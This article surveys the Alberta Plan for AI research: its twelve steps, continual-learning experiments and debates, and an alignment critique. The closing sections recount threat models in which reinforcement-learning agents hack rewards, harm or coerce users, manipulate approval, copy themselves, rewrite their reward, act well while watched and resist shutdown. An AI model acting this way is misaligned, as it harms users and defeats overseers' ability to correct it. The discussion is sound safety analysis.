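# Reception and criticism of the Alberta Plan for AI Research

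## What the Alberta Plan proposes

The Alberta Plan is a long-term programme of basic research in artificial intelligence. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, 2022) sets out twelve steps towards a machine that learns from its own experience for as long as it runs and whose only goal is to maximize a numerical signal called reward. By contrast, the large language models behind today's chatbots learn mainly from human text, and their weights (the adjustable numbers that hold what they have learned) normally stay fixed after release. Few published responses address the plan by name. Most concern Sutton's later writing or reward-maximizing machines in general.

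All three authors are researchers at the University of Alberta. From 2017 until January 2023 they also led DeepMind Alberta, the Edmonton office of Google's AI laboratory (Hemmadi, 2025, *What rose from the ashes of DeepMind Alberta*). Sutton, the best known of them, won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and wrote the standard textbook on the plan's central method. In July 2026 he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue learning from experience (Cole, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

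Sutton and his co-authors posted the first version of the plan on 23 August 2022. A revised draft is dated October 2022, and another version followed in March 2023. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) gives March 2023 as the plan's publication date. The October draft and the latest text are almost identical. In both, Sutton and colleagues call the plan "provisional, a draft, a working plan", give it a horizon of 5 to 10 years, and aim it at gaps in the understanding of intelligence, leaving applications of existing methods to others.

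### Learning from reward

The plan belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The system is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each of many short time steps, the agent takes an action, which affects what it observes next, and receives an observation and a reward. The observation may be large, such as a camera image, but it never reveals the full state of the world. The reward is a single number, and the agent's ultimate goal is to make the total over time as large as possible. The plan defines "experience" as these three streams of observations, actions and rewards, which are all the agent has access to.

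Reinforcement learning relies on a value function, the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. The agent needs this estimate because many good actions bring reward only later, so always taking the action with the highest immediate reward would work badly. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. Learning consists largely of improving the value function and the policy together. Better value estimates show which actions to favour, and the resulting behaviour supplies new data for the estimates.

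Most of this is textbook material, but Sutton and colleagues name four features that distinguish their approach. The first is its reliance on ordinary experience, without special training sets, human assistance or access to the inner workings of the environment. They grant that human input can improve a system in many ways, but argue that methods that use it typically fail to improve in step with computing power. The argument comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which Sutton claimed that general methods using ever more computation eventually outperform methods that build in researchers' knowledge.

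The Alberta Plan also proposes temporal uniformity, which means that the agent's algorithms treat every moment alike. If the agent learns at all, it learns on every step, and it likewise plans and forms new concepts on every step. It has no separate training period, so it keeps learning while in use. The Alberta Plan describes this rule as partly a self-imposed discipline and accepts that some situations may justify breaking it.

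The Alberta Plan also stresses the limits of computation. Computing power grows exponentially but is never infinite, and an agent has to act before it has finished thinking. A short time step lets it react quickly but leaves it less time to find the best action. Sutton explained the reasoning behind this emphasis in a talk summarized in *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a 'grand scientific prize'* (2022), published by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), a research centre in Edmonton. He argued that the world will always be larger and more complex than any mind inside it, so an agent can only approximate the world and must keep correcting that approximation as the world changes.

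The remaining feature is the presence of other agents. People and other machines may respond to what the agent does, so it may have to learn to communicate, cooperate and compete. The Alberta Plan also includes here assistants and prostheses, which are devices that learn in order to help a person act or think.

### The base agent

The plan's starting design has four parts, all of which may learn: perception, reactive policies, value functions and a transition model. Perception summarizes the agent's experience so far as the state, which the other parts use. The reactive policies turn the state into action. The primary policy controls what the agent does, and others may optimize quantities other than reward. Each policy has its own value function. The transition model holds the agent's knowledge of how the world works and predicts the next state and reward from a given state and action.

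The agent runs perception, its policies and its value functions on every time step, and plans in the background whenever it has capacity. To plan, it takes a state, imagines an action, and uses the transition model to predict the reward and next state. It adds the predicted reward to the value of the predicted next state to get a new estimate of how good the action would be, then adjusts its policies and value functions accordingly. Planning lets the agent change its behaviour without trying everything for real, and the Alberta Plan presents it as necessary for rapid adaptation.

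The Alberta Plan acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build much of what it proposes. It calls perception perhaps the least understood part, since researchers have mostly designed it by hand. Planning works in simple cases, but it "remains unclear" how to do it well in general, with approximate models and chance events.

### The twelve steps

The steps are meant to bring out hard problems early, each in the simplest setting where it arises. According to Amii, Sutton described the plan in his talk as a retreat to the foundations of reinforcement learning in order to rebuild them for a world that changes. The order of the steps is loose, and researchers may start with any of them.

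Steps 1 to 6 revise the basic learning methods. Step 1 shows how modest the starting point is. A learner receives a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and tries to match a target, while the correct weights drift slowly over time. After each example it corrects itself by a simple rule:

new weight = old weight + step size × error × input (rescaled to a standard range)

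The step size controls how fast a weight changes. An expert usually picks one step size for the whole system. Sutton and colleagues want an algorithm to set a separate step size for each weight and keep adjusting it, so that weights on inputs that matter change quickly and the others hardly change. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

In step 2 the learner also builds new features, which are signals it computes by combining existing ones. It can maintain only a limited number, so it has to test them and discard the weaker ones. In step 3 the learner moves from isolated examples to a continuous stream and predicts future totals of many signals besides reward. In step 4 it also chooses actions. Steps 5 and 6 deal with agents that never stop. Such an agent's total reward may grow without limit, which makes the total useless for comparing policies. The agent instead learns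 its average reward per step and judges situations by how much the rewards that follow exceed or fall short of that average. The Alberta Plan notes that many existing test problems come in separate episodes and need to be converted to endless versions.

Steps 7 to 9 add planning. Step 7 develops planning methods for average reward, and step 8 combines the pieces into a first complete prototype, whose model looks only one time step ahead. The authors expect this prototype to be "weak and limited in many ways". Step 9 concerns which imagined situations the agent should spend its planning time on, which greatly affects how efficient planning is.

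A one-step model is poorly suited to planning far ahead. A robot that predicts a tenth of a second at a time would need tens of thousands of predictions to plan an hour's errand. Steps 10 and 11, the most distinctive part of the plan, address this by having the agent create its own larger units of thought and action. Step 11 is the Oak architecture, which Sutton now writes as OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a learned skill made up of a policy and a condition for stopping.

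In a lecture at MIT, Sutton illustrated the process with the example of a baby moving from toy to toy and trying to make a toy repeat its sound, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

1. The agent has a feature that is high when the sound occurs, and the feature ranks as useful enough to deserve attention.
2. The agent makes the feature into a subtask: bring about the sound. The subtask counts ordinary reward along the way and adds a bonus for ending when the feature is high, so a route to the sound that costs a lot of reward scores poorly.
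3. By practice the agent learns an option that solves the subtask, perhaps reaching for the toy, shaking it, and stopping at the sound.
4. It learns a model of that option, which predicts the state it will be in when the option ends and the reward it will have collected by then.
5. It plans with the model, treating "make the toy sound" as a single move.

Step 10 ends there, and Oak adds continual review of every element. If planning never benefits from the model of the toy option, the agent eventually deletes the model, the option and the subtask, and gives their place to another feature. The ranking of features also changes. The designers supply the reward and the procedure, but the agent sets its own intermediate goals, which may change over time. Oak also includes an "option keyboard", which lets the agent combine several skills at once, like notes in a chord.

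Sutton has since developed the design. Amii's 2025 abstract, *The OaK Architecture*, makes the construction of new features an explicit first stage and extends the individual step sizes of step 1 to the whole system. Hemmadi reported that Sutton was still working on step 1 in September 2025, although the plan allows work on several steps at once. At MIT in May 2026, Sutton said that OaK needs reliable continual learning, that "we don't have it yet", and that this was the main reason he could show no large-scale examples. Conventional networks that keep learning tend to forget old skills or lose the ability to learn new ones.

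Step 12 of the Alberta Plan is to demonstrate an agent that helps a second agent, human or machine, make faster and better decisions. A first version would mainly supply predictions, and a later one would form policies and plans on its partner's behalf. The Alberta Plan acknowledges that its last steps are the least concrete.

### Consequences, and Bowling's part

In 2022, according to Amii, Sutton put the chance of an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030 at about one in four and compared the step to the rise of life on Earth. The plan discusses the consequences of the research in two sentences near its opening. Sutton and colleagues predict profound effects on the economy, society and individual lives. They acknowledge that the consequences are hard to foresee and that any powerful technology has a "potential for abuse", but say, without giving an argument, that they are convinced more far-sighted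 and complex intelligence "will overall be good for the world".

The plan contains nothing more on the subject. The words "safety" and "alignment" (getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend) appear in neither the October 2022 draft nor the latest version. The only danger the plan mentions is abuse, which most naturally means people putting the technology to bad use. It does not discuss agents that do harm by pursuing their reward in ways nobody wanted, or who should choose the reward and how. A technical research plan need not cover everything, and this one covers little besides algorithms, but its authors did choose to comment on whether the outcome would be good.

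It is hard to establish how much each of them shaped the text. Sutton has been the plan's public voice, and Amii said he developed it alongside Bowling and Pilarski. Bowling made his name with games. His group built poker programs that beat professionals, and he led the creation of a widely used set of Atari games for testing AI. Amii's *Michael Bowling* and the University of Alberta's *Michael Bowling, PhD* both focus on that work and don't mention the plan. Hemmadi writes that Bowling's group at DeepMind Alberta also worked on games, while Sutton's worked on the fundamentals of reinforcement learning.

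Bowling's later research takes up one of the plan's main themes. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that standard practices in reinforcement learning do not suit agents that never stop learning. Researchers usually train an agent, freeze it, and compare its expected total reward with that of the best possible policy. But if one fixed policy were always best, the agent could stop learning once it found that policy, and in a world without resets, researchers cannot rerun the agent's life to measure an expected total. Bowling and Elelimy propose evaluating an agent in the situations it actually reaches, by how much more reward it could have expected from each one under some systematic change to its policy, such as replacing it with a single fixed policy. If the average shortfall shrinks towards zero for every change under consideration,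 the agent is adapting well. They admit that the measure cannot properly rank two agents, because each will have reached different situations.

The proposal changes how researchers should evaluate an agent but not the agent's goal, which is still to maximize reward. Bowling and Elelimy base that assumption on a 2023 theorem that Bowling co-wrote. They do not discuss how such agents would affect society. Bowling is a named author of the plan, which includes a hopeful sentence about the world, but neither this paper nor his two profiles link him to the views on humanity's future that Sutton has since made public.

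## The case for agents that keep learning, and the doubts about it

Sutton wants agents that never stop learning mainly because he thinks the world will always be more complex than any agent in it. He and his former doctoral student Khurram Javed call this the big world hypothesis, and they explain it in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Part of the complexity comes from other minds. Javed argues that even the two largest AI systems could not model each other, because each would be as complex as the other. An agent's approximations can suit only the part of the world it is in now, so it has to refit them whenever it moves to another part.

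Sutton and Javed don't think more training data would solve this, and they are especially doubtful about synthetic data, which AI companies generate by machine to supplement a limited supply of human text. Sutton calls it "a big mistake" because a program can only simulate a tiny world. Javed adds that people still have to decide which synthetic data are worth learning from. To prepare the right data for a drone that steers by echolocation, for example, they would first have to work out how such a drone should fly. A drone that learned from its own flights could skip that step. Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, objected that newer self-driving car companies have trained very effectively in simulation. Javed replied that their engineers presumably had to keep comparing the simulator with the road and correcting it. He wants the agent to build and correct its own simulator.

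Other work has made the hypothesis more precise. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* describes a setting in which an agent, whatever its capacity, is limited because it is part of its environment. Kumar et al. (2025), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited computing power can gain from adapting forever, even if the world never changes.

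These arguments support adaptation, but they don't establish that an agent has to adapt by changing its weights. It can also adapt by keeping notes or rereading earlier conversations. The case for the plan therefore depends on whether changing the weights achieves something these methods can't.

### Changing one weight and sparing another

Javed says that if a large network updates its weights on a single new example during use, the update damages what the network already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says it is "totally curable", and his cure begins with the separate step sizes in step 1 of the plan.

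This example of the step 1 rule leaves out the rescaling of inputs. A learner with two inputs has the weights 2 and 3, which used to be correct, but the world has changed and the correct weights are now 2 and 5. Given the inputs 1 and 1, the learner predicts 2 + 3 = 5. The right answer is 7, so its error is 2. It then adds step size × error × input to each weight.

| | Step sizes | New weights | Output for inputs (1, 1); correct: 7 | Output for inputs (1, 0); correct: 2 |
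|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared step size | 0.25 and 0.25 | 2.5 and 3.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Separate step sizes | 0.01 and 0.49 | 2.02 and 3.98 | 6 | 2.02 |

Both versions halve the error on the example they have just seen. The version with a shared step size does this partly by changing a weight that was already correct, which causes an error the next time the first input appears alone. Separate step sizes leave that weight almost unchanged. Sutton expects most weights in a large network to have tiny step sizes, so that new examples change only those that need changing.

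The hard part is finding the right step sizes without knowing the answer beforehand. IDBD, an algorithm that Sutton published in 1992, raises a weight's step size when successive corrections push the weight in the same direction and lowers it when they cancel out. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, compares IDBD with Adam and RMSProp, two common methods that also adjust step sizes. On simple problems, IDBD consistently improved the step sizes, while the other two did not and could even move them away from better values. The comparison supports step 1 in the simple setting for which Sutton and his co-authors designed it, but doesn't show whether IDBD works in a large network.

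### Networks that stop being able to learn

Besides forgetting what it has learned, a network can lose its plasticity, meaning its ability to learn new things. The best-known evidence comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* with Sutton as a co-author.

Their main experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They paired up its 1,000 categories to make a long series of equally difficult tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. One network learned the tasks in turn, with 1,200 training pictures and 200 test pictures for each. On early tasks it classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task its accuracy had fallen to about that of a linear network (one with no intermediate layers) or lower. The exact result depended on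 the step size, but no setting prevented the decline.

Dohare and colleagues found the same pattern in reinforcement learning. They trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with PPO, a standard algorithm, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even with constant friction, performance collapsed after improving for about 3 million steps. Most of the network's artificial neurons had gone dormant.

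Their remedy is continual backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation gives a network random weights once, at the start, and then adjusts them to reduce error. The new version keeps adding a little randomness:

1. It keeps a running score for each unit, based on how active the unit is and how large its outgoing weights are.
2. Every so often it resets the unit with the lowest score and gives it fresh random incoming weights.
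3. It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that the newcomer doesn't disturb what the network already does.
4. It protects the new unit from another reset until the unit has had time to prove useful.

The algorithm rarely resets units. In one experiment, it replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates. Replacing units this way is a simple form of the feature testing in the plan's step 2.

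Continual backpropagation performed best on the picture tasks and largely preserved plasticity in the walking robot. But a much older technique, which pulls all weights towards zero, also kept the network learning for at least 5,000 picture tasks. The team had to combine the two in the robot experiments because continual backpropagation alone was too sensitive to its settings.

The networks were also small. In 2024 a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much, so it was unclear whether the problem affected them. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) have begun to answer this. They trained models of the same general type as today's chatbots on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) each time. After every cycle they copied the model and measured how quickly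 the copy learned Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight.

At first, practice in other languages helped. Eventually every model, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, became slower to learn. The decline started later in larger models, but doubling a model's size delayed it only by a factor of about 1.8. Extrapolating, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues expect a model with 1 billion parameters to start declining after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. The three smaller models they trained on a constant mixture of languages declined too, so switching tasks can't be the whole cause.

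This finding supports the plan's diagnosis, although Hernandez-Garcia also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, so it is not a fully independent check. The measured changes were also small enough for differences between the languages to obscure them, and much milder than the collapse of the walking robot. The study did not test continual backpropagation, so it is still unknown whether that remedy works in language models.

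### Doubts about the remedy and the measurements

Results for continual backpropagation elsewhere are mixed. In *A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks* (2025), it helped a network keep learning and retain what it had learned from roughly the last ten tasks, but the network forgot older ones. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that it generally failed to beat the unmodified algorithm on simulated movement tasks. The researchers suspect that the difficulty there was keeping old knowledge rather than acquiring new knowledge. These results would probably not surprise Sutton, because his proposed solution to forgetting combines new units with separate step sizes, and continual backpropagation supplies only the new units. He has not yet demonstrated the combination on a large scale.

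Another worry is how researchers choose an algorithm's settings. In *Position*, Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025) try to explain why recent progress in continual reinforcement learning has been mixed. They object to lifetime tuning, which means trying out settings over an agent's whole life and reporting the best. An agent in the real world has only one life, so nobody can tune it this way. The objection also bears on the *Nature* paper, because Dohare and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings for the picture tasks by its average accuracy over all 5,000 tasks. The comparison between algorithms was fair, but it doesn't show how well continual backpropagation would do with settings picked in advance.

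Bowling's 2025 paper is partly support for continual learning and partly a warning about how to study it. In the final version, written with David Szepesvari and Martha White, Bowling and Elelimy accept the big world hypothesis and add an experiment. They made a simulated swimming robot's task endless and trained ten agents on it with PPO. Within 20 million steps, all ten had stopped learning and failed. The researchers had saved copies of each network during training, and the best saved copy would almost always have earned more reward from the agent's current position than the current network. The network was therefore large enough to represent good behaviour, but the learning process had lost it.

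Standard methods fail when learning never stops, as Sutton maintains, but on this task an agent that stopped learning at the right moment would have beaten one that carried on. Bowling and his colleagues say that continual learning will show its value only in environments that require it, and that the field has few such tests.

The critics, who include a co-author of the plan, also question whether average reward can show that an agent is learning well. Steps 5 to 7 of the plan rely on this measure. When some choices are irreversible, a high average may only mean that the agent was lucky in where it ended up. They illustrate a similar problem with expected reward using an agent that must choose left or right without any information. Left leads to endless rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, and right leads to endless games of Go against a strong player. A mediocre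 learner that happens to go left will outscore an excellent one that goes right.

### Who has taken the plan up

The organizations most closely linked to the plan are connected to it through Sutton. In 2023, according to Taproot Edmonton, he was planning OpenMind Research, a non-profit group to carry out the plan after DeepMind's Edmonton office closed. He later worked at Keen Technologies, an AI company that the programmer John Carmack founded. In July 2026 he and Javed left Keen to start Oak Lab. Sutton explained that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

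Cole reported that Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a few light bulbs. Javed acknowledges that this is impossible today, since storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He and Sutton are counting on more efficient algorithms and five to ten years of hardware improvements.

Much of the public enthusiasm comes from people with a stake in the work. Amii, which promoted the plan as the pursuit of a "grand scientific prize", is the authors' own institute. Sequoia Capital is a venture capital firm, and Sutton mentions in its interview that he had talked to the hosts that day about investing. Praise from either is weak evidence that the plan is sound, though the Sequoia hosts did press Sutton on several points.

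Independent use of the plan is harder to find. The clearest case is a software project by the doctoral student Keith Lawson. In *Implementation of the Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Lawson marks step 1 as complete but does not promise to build the rest. According to the project's site, *Alberta Framework*, the aim is to show that learned step sizes can match or beat those an expert has tuned by hand. *TreeLoRA* (2025), a continual learning method that trains small add-on sets of weights, lists the plan among its references, which is thin evidence of influence.

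The plan's view that AI agents need to keep learning has much wider support than its twelve steps. According to the keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), researchers often name continual learning as a major missing component of modern AI. Someone can agree with that and still expect the solution to come from language models.

### Whether language models are enough

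On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel presented Sutton with the view that language models could be the foundation for learning from experience. On this view, an agent gets broad knowledge from human text and then improves it through trial and error.

Sutton and Javed accept more of this than their rhetoric suggests. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton calls language models an "amazing scientific breakthrough" and estimates that they make up perhaps a quarter of intelligence. Javed doesn't object to training a model on human data before release, and says the big disagreement is only about what happens after release, when the model stops learning. He also grants that the coding company Cursor already practises a form of continual learning by collecting data from many users and updating its models in batches. He complains that this is inefficient and that an individual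 user can't teach the model anything specific.

Defenders of language models can point to in-context learning, which is picking up a pattern from examples in the current conversation without changing the weights. The forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes this ability as often about as efficient as a human's. But what the model picks up disappears when the conversation ends, and the post compares the model to a patient who can't form new long-term memories. Saved notes can carry facts from one conversation to the next, but it is less clear that they can carry a skill. Javed draws a comparison with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. He thinks that kind of change requires updating the weights.

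The practical disagreement is about whether to start with an existing language model or train a new one. Javed would train a new one from scratch. He doubts that continual learning can simply be added to an existing model, because his methods learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge. If he is wrong, AI companies could add it to their existing systems, and much of the rest of the plan would become optional.

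### Mathematics, freelance work and the plan's progress

Language models have meanwhile kept improving without the plan. Sutton accepted in the 2026 interview that AI can do mathematics, but he doesn't count this against his view. He says AI still can't learn a model of the world and then plan with it, which mathematics doesn't require because the rules are known. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, computes exactly what each step does, so an AI system using it never has to learn the effects of its actions from experience. This is a good point, and it limits what success in mathematics can show about robots or other agents in the physical world.

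It doesn't justify everything Sutton and Javed said in the same interview, however. Sutton found it weird to think that a system that no longer learns could have PhD-level expertise. A model with fixed weights that proves a hard new theorem is evidence against this view, whether or not it had to learn the rules. Javed said that current systems completely lack the ability to form new abstractions and plan with them. Proofs are weaker evidence against that claim, because a proof can be new without using new concepts.

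Freelance work is a tougher test for the plan's supporters because Sutton's answer about mathematics doesn't cover it. No program can compute whether a client will like a design, and a brief always leaves something to judgement. Where language models do such work well, supporters can reasonably reply that success on separate projects doesn't show that an agent gets better at working for the same client over a year. The success may also come from new models that companies have trained rather than from agents learning on the job. But this reply accepts that retraining by engineers can produce progress on varied practical work, which weakens the claim that learning during use is essential to that progress. A better test would give an agent a long series of related jobs and compare its results with those of the same model using only saved notes.

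Progress on the plan has been slow. In the 2026 interview Sutton described step 2, which he now calls continual deep learning, as almost the most important step because it "unlocks everything else". He hoped to achieve it "in the next couple years". The plan was already four years into a horizon of five to ten, though its steps can overlap, so some of the ten later ones may already be under way. Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, and thinks this is why large companies, tied to their existing products, can't follow the same path. He may be right, but then poor results in the next few years would be only weak evidence against the plan, so its supporters need to say what would be stronger evidence against it.

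## The objection that the plan has no account of alignment

Sutton and colleagues write that reward "defines the ultimate goal of the agent", but they don't discuss how anyone should choose the reward or change it later. This would matter if the research succeeded and someone built the agent of step 11, which learns for as long as it runs, plans far ahead and sets its own intermediate goals, all to collect as much reward as it can. Everyone else would then have a strong interest in what earns the reward, and in whether people could still correct the agent if they had chosen the reward badly.

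The main safety objection to the plan is that it has no account of alignment. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the fullest version of this objection in a reply to a later essay that Sutton co-wrote, though the reply doesn't mention the plan.

Some of the plan's commitments make this gap harder to fill. Companies now steer language models partly by having people compare answers and training the models towards the preferred ones, but the Alberta Plan gives low priority to methods that depend on human help. It also calls for no separate training period, which removes the usual point at which developers stop, test a system and decide whether to release it. Oak's subtasks offer some protection because they count ordinary reward along the way. This ties the goals the agent invents to the reward its designers supplied, which helps only if that reward is a good one.

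Soon after the Alberta Plan appeared, a competition essay on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, described it as a roadmap for pursuing AI while establishing safe research practices, and as largely about understanding how neural networks reach their predictions. Neither description fits the plan, which has no account of alignment. Sutton and his co-authors want to understand intelligence by working out how to build it, not by inspecting a trained network to find out why it did something. The same essay also warns that reinforcement learning agents exploit badly defined objectives and may seek power in order to score higher, which applies to the plan much better than the essay's praise does.

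### The defence, and a theorem about reward

The obvious defence is that the plan is basic research. According to Amii, Sutton presented it in his 2022 talk as a direct attempt to understand intelligence, and a general theory of learning from reward has to leave the reward unspecified. Whoever builds an agent for a particular purpose can choose its reward, and the rest of society can debate that choice.

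This is a reasonable defence of steps 1 to 7, which develop methods that would be useful whatever the agent is for. It is weaker for the complete prototypes that follow, because someone has to give each one a reward before switching it on. The defence also assumes that others can work out a good reward once the machine is ready.

A theorem that Bowling co-wrote might seem to support that assumption. It concerns Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of one reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find exactly when the claim holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. They prove that a reward can express the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

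1. **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which is better.
4. **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

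The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic theory of rational choice. They guarantee that a single number, the utility u, can represent the ranking. The fifth condition lets that number break down into rewards for individual steps. In symbols it is

u(step, then A) − u(step, then B) = γ × [u(A) − u(B)]

Now let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and give it a utility of 0. The equation becomes

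u(step, then A) = r + γ × u(A)

where r is the utility of the step on its own. This r is the reward. If the first step is worth 2, the rest of the history is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the whole history is worth 2 + 9 = 11.

Some sensible goals fail these conditions, including goals with a firm limit on harm. Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips as possible from a self-driving car, provided that the expected risk is at most 2 on some scale. A fast policy makes 10 trips at a risk of 3, and a cautious one makes 6 trips at a risk of 1, so the company has to prefer the cautious policy. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the car follows the chosen policy or a very slow one, which makes 4 trips at no risk. Choosing the fast policy then gives an average of 7 trips at a risk of 1.5, while choosing the cautious one gives 5 trips at a risk of 0.5. Both are within the limit, so the company now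 prefers the fast policy. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward of this kind can express the company's goal. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example of the same problem. A designer who wants a firm limit would have to settle for a penalty for risk instead.

Even when a goal meets all five conditions, the theorem only establishes that a suitable reward exists. Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm for constructing it, but the algorithm needs a ranking that already satisfies the conditions, and it has to sort every possible pairing of an observation with an action. There are 2^100 possible black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, more than a million trillion trillion, so nobody could supply a ranking over the camera images that the plan's agent might receive.

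The paper gives the defence some support. One section describes a designer who holds the preferences, may observe more than the agent does, and passes it a reward, which is the division of labour the defence assumes. But unlike real designers, the designer in the theorem already knows how to rank every outcome.

### What Silver and Sutton add

Sutton has since helped outline an answer. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that AI systems will soon learn mainly from their own experience and will surpass humans in many fields by doing so.

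Silver and Sutton's essay doesn't cite the Alberta Plan but shares most of its outlook. In both, agents learn throughout their lifetimes, plan with a model of the world that they keep correcting, and break long tasks into learned skills. Silver and Sutton are more optimistic about existing methods, however. They think today's technology is already a good enough foundation, and they count adapting within a conversation as learning from experience, even if the model's weights don't change.

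They also discuss at length where rewards should come from, which the plan does not. They object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its results, since an agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. A grounded reward for a cake recipe could come from someone who has eaten the cake, rather than from an expert who has only judged the recipe. Other grounded rewards could be based on exam results, carbon dioxide levels or profit.

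Silver and Sutton recognize that an agent devoted to one such signal doesn't look like an assistant that people can direct as they wish. They propose a reward that adapts to the user:

1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network, which serves as the reward function, picks out relevant measurements and combines them into one number. For fitness it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.
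3. The agent learns to make that number as large as possible.
4. The user says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the way the network chooses and combines the measurements.

The system therefore optimizes on two levels. At the upper level it searches for a reward function that satisfies the user, and at the lower level it searches for behaviour that scores well on that function. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback can guide a great deal of independent learning.

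"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, is also more open about danger than the plan, which comments only briefly on consequences. It acknowledges that people will have fewer chances to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals independently, and that AI may become harder to interpret as it moves away from human ways of thinking. It also describes some possible safety benefits, though with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". An agent could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. People could correct a bad reward step by step, so that an agent told to make paperclips would get a different reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. Physical experiments take time, which may slow down any AI that is improving itself.

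"The Alberta Plan for AI Research" says that an agent that learns from experience could find ways around malfunctioning hardware. This example can also count against the plan, because an agent with that skill could find ways around an off switch.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future AI will probably be reinforcement learning agents. He has worked for years on aligning such agents, and he thinks the reward Silver and Sutton propose would produce one that doesn't care whether people live or die.

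Byrnes is answering the 2025 essay, but his technical argument applies to the plan. It concerns agents with a policy, a learned value function and a model for planning, and the plan's base agent has all three. The plan also lacks the adaptive reward he criticizes, so it has even less protection against the problems he describes.

Byrnes begins with reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. For example, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles collecting points instead of finishing the course. An agent told to improve someone's fitness could raise its score by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. If the reward also included hours of sleep, the agent could drug the user. A sufficiently powerful agent could force the user to exercise forever under threat of death, and prevent anyone from switching it off. These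 plans sound absurd to people because they know what "improve my fitness" means, but the reward function contains only measurements.

A better reward function would not remove the second problem, goal misgeneralization. An agent considering a new plan can't check how much reward the plan will bring, so it relies on its value function. Training makes the value function match the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones, which inventive plans tend to lead to. Byrnes gives the example of addictive drugs, which many people refuse to try because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking them would be highly rewarding to the brain. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the pleasure, changing their own reward to suit what they already value. People usually admire this, but the designer of an AI agent would have reason to worry if the agent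 did the same.

Ordinary mistakes of this sort correct themselves. The agent carries out its plan, gets less reward than it expected and lowers its estimate. But if its plan was to copy itself onto other computers or rewrite its reward function, the correction comes too late to prevent this.

Developers already deal with both problems by trial and error: they train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change something and try again. Byrnes expects this to produce impressive, profitable systems for some time, but to stop working once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. Such an agent would plan around being shut down, much as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might behave well while people are watching and look for a way to escape their control. Byrnes also fears that trial and error would hide the early signs of this, because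 developers would train away each visible failure and conclude that they had solved the problem.

Byrnes argues that if user approval is part of the reward, the agent can earn more by pressuring or manipulating people into approving. Silver and Sutton might object that in their two-level system, feedback only selects the reward function. Byrnes, who says he isn't certain he has understood the proposal, imagines feedback setting the weights on 100 measurements. He calls the range of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that every possible combination would be dangerous for a powerful agent to maximize, so a clever way of choosing between them doesn't help.

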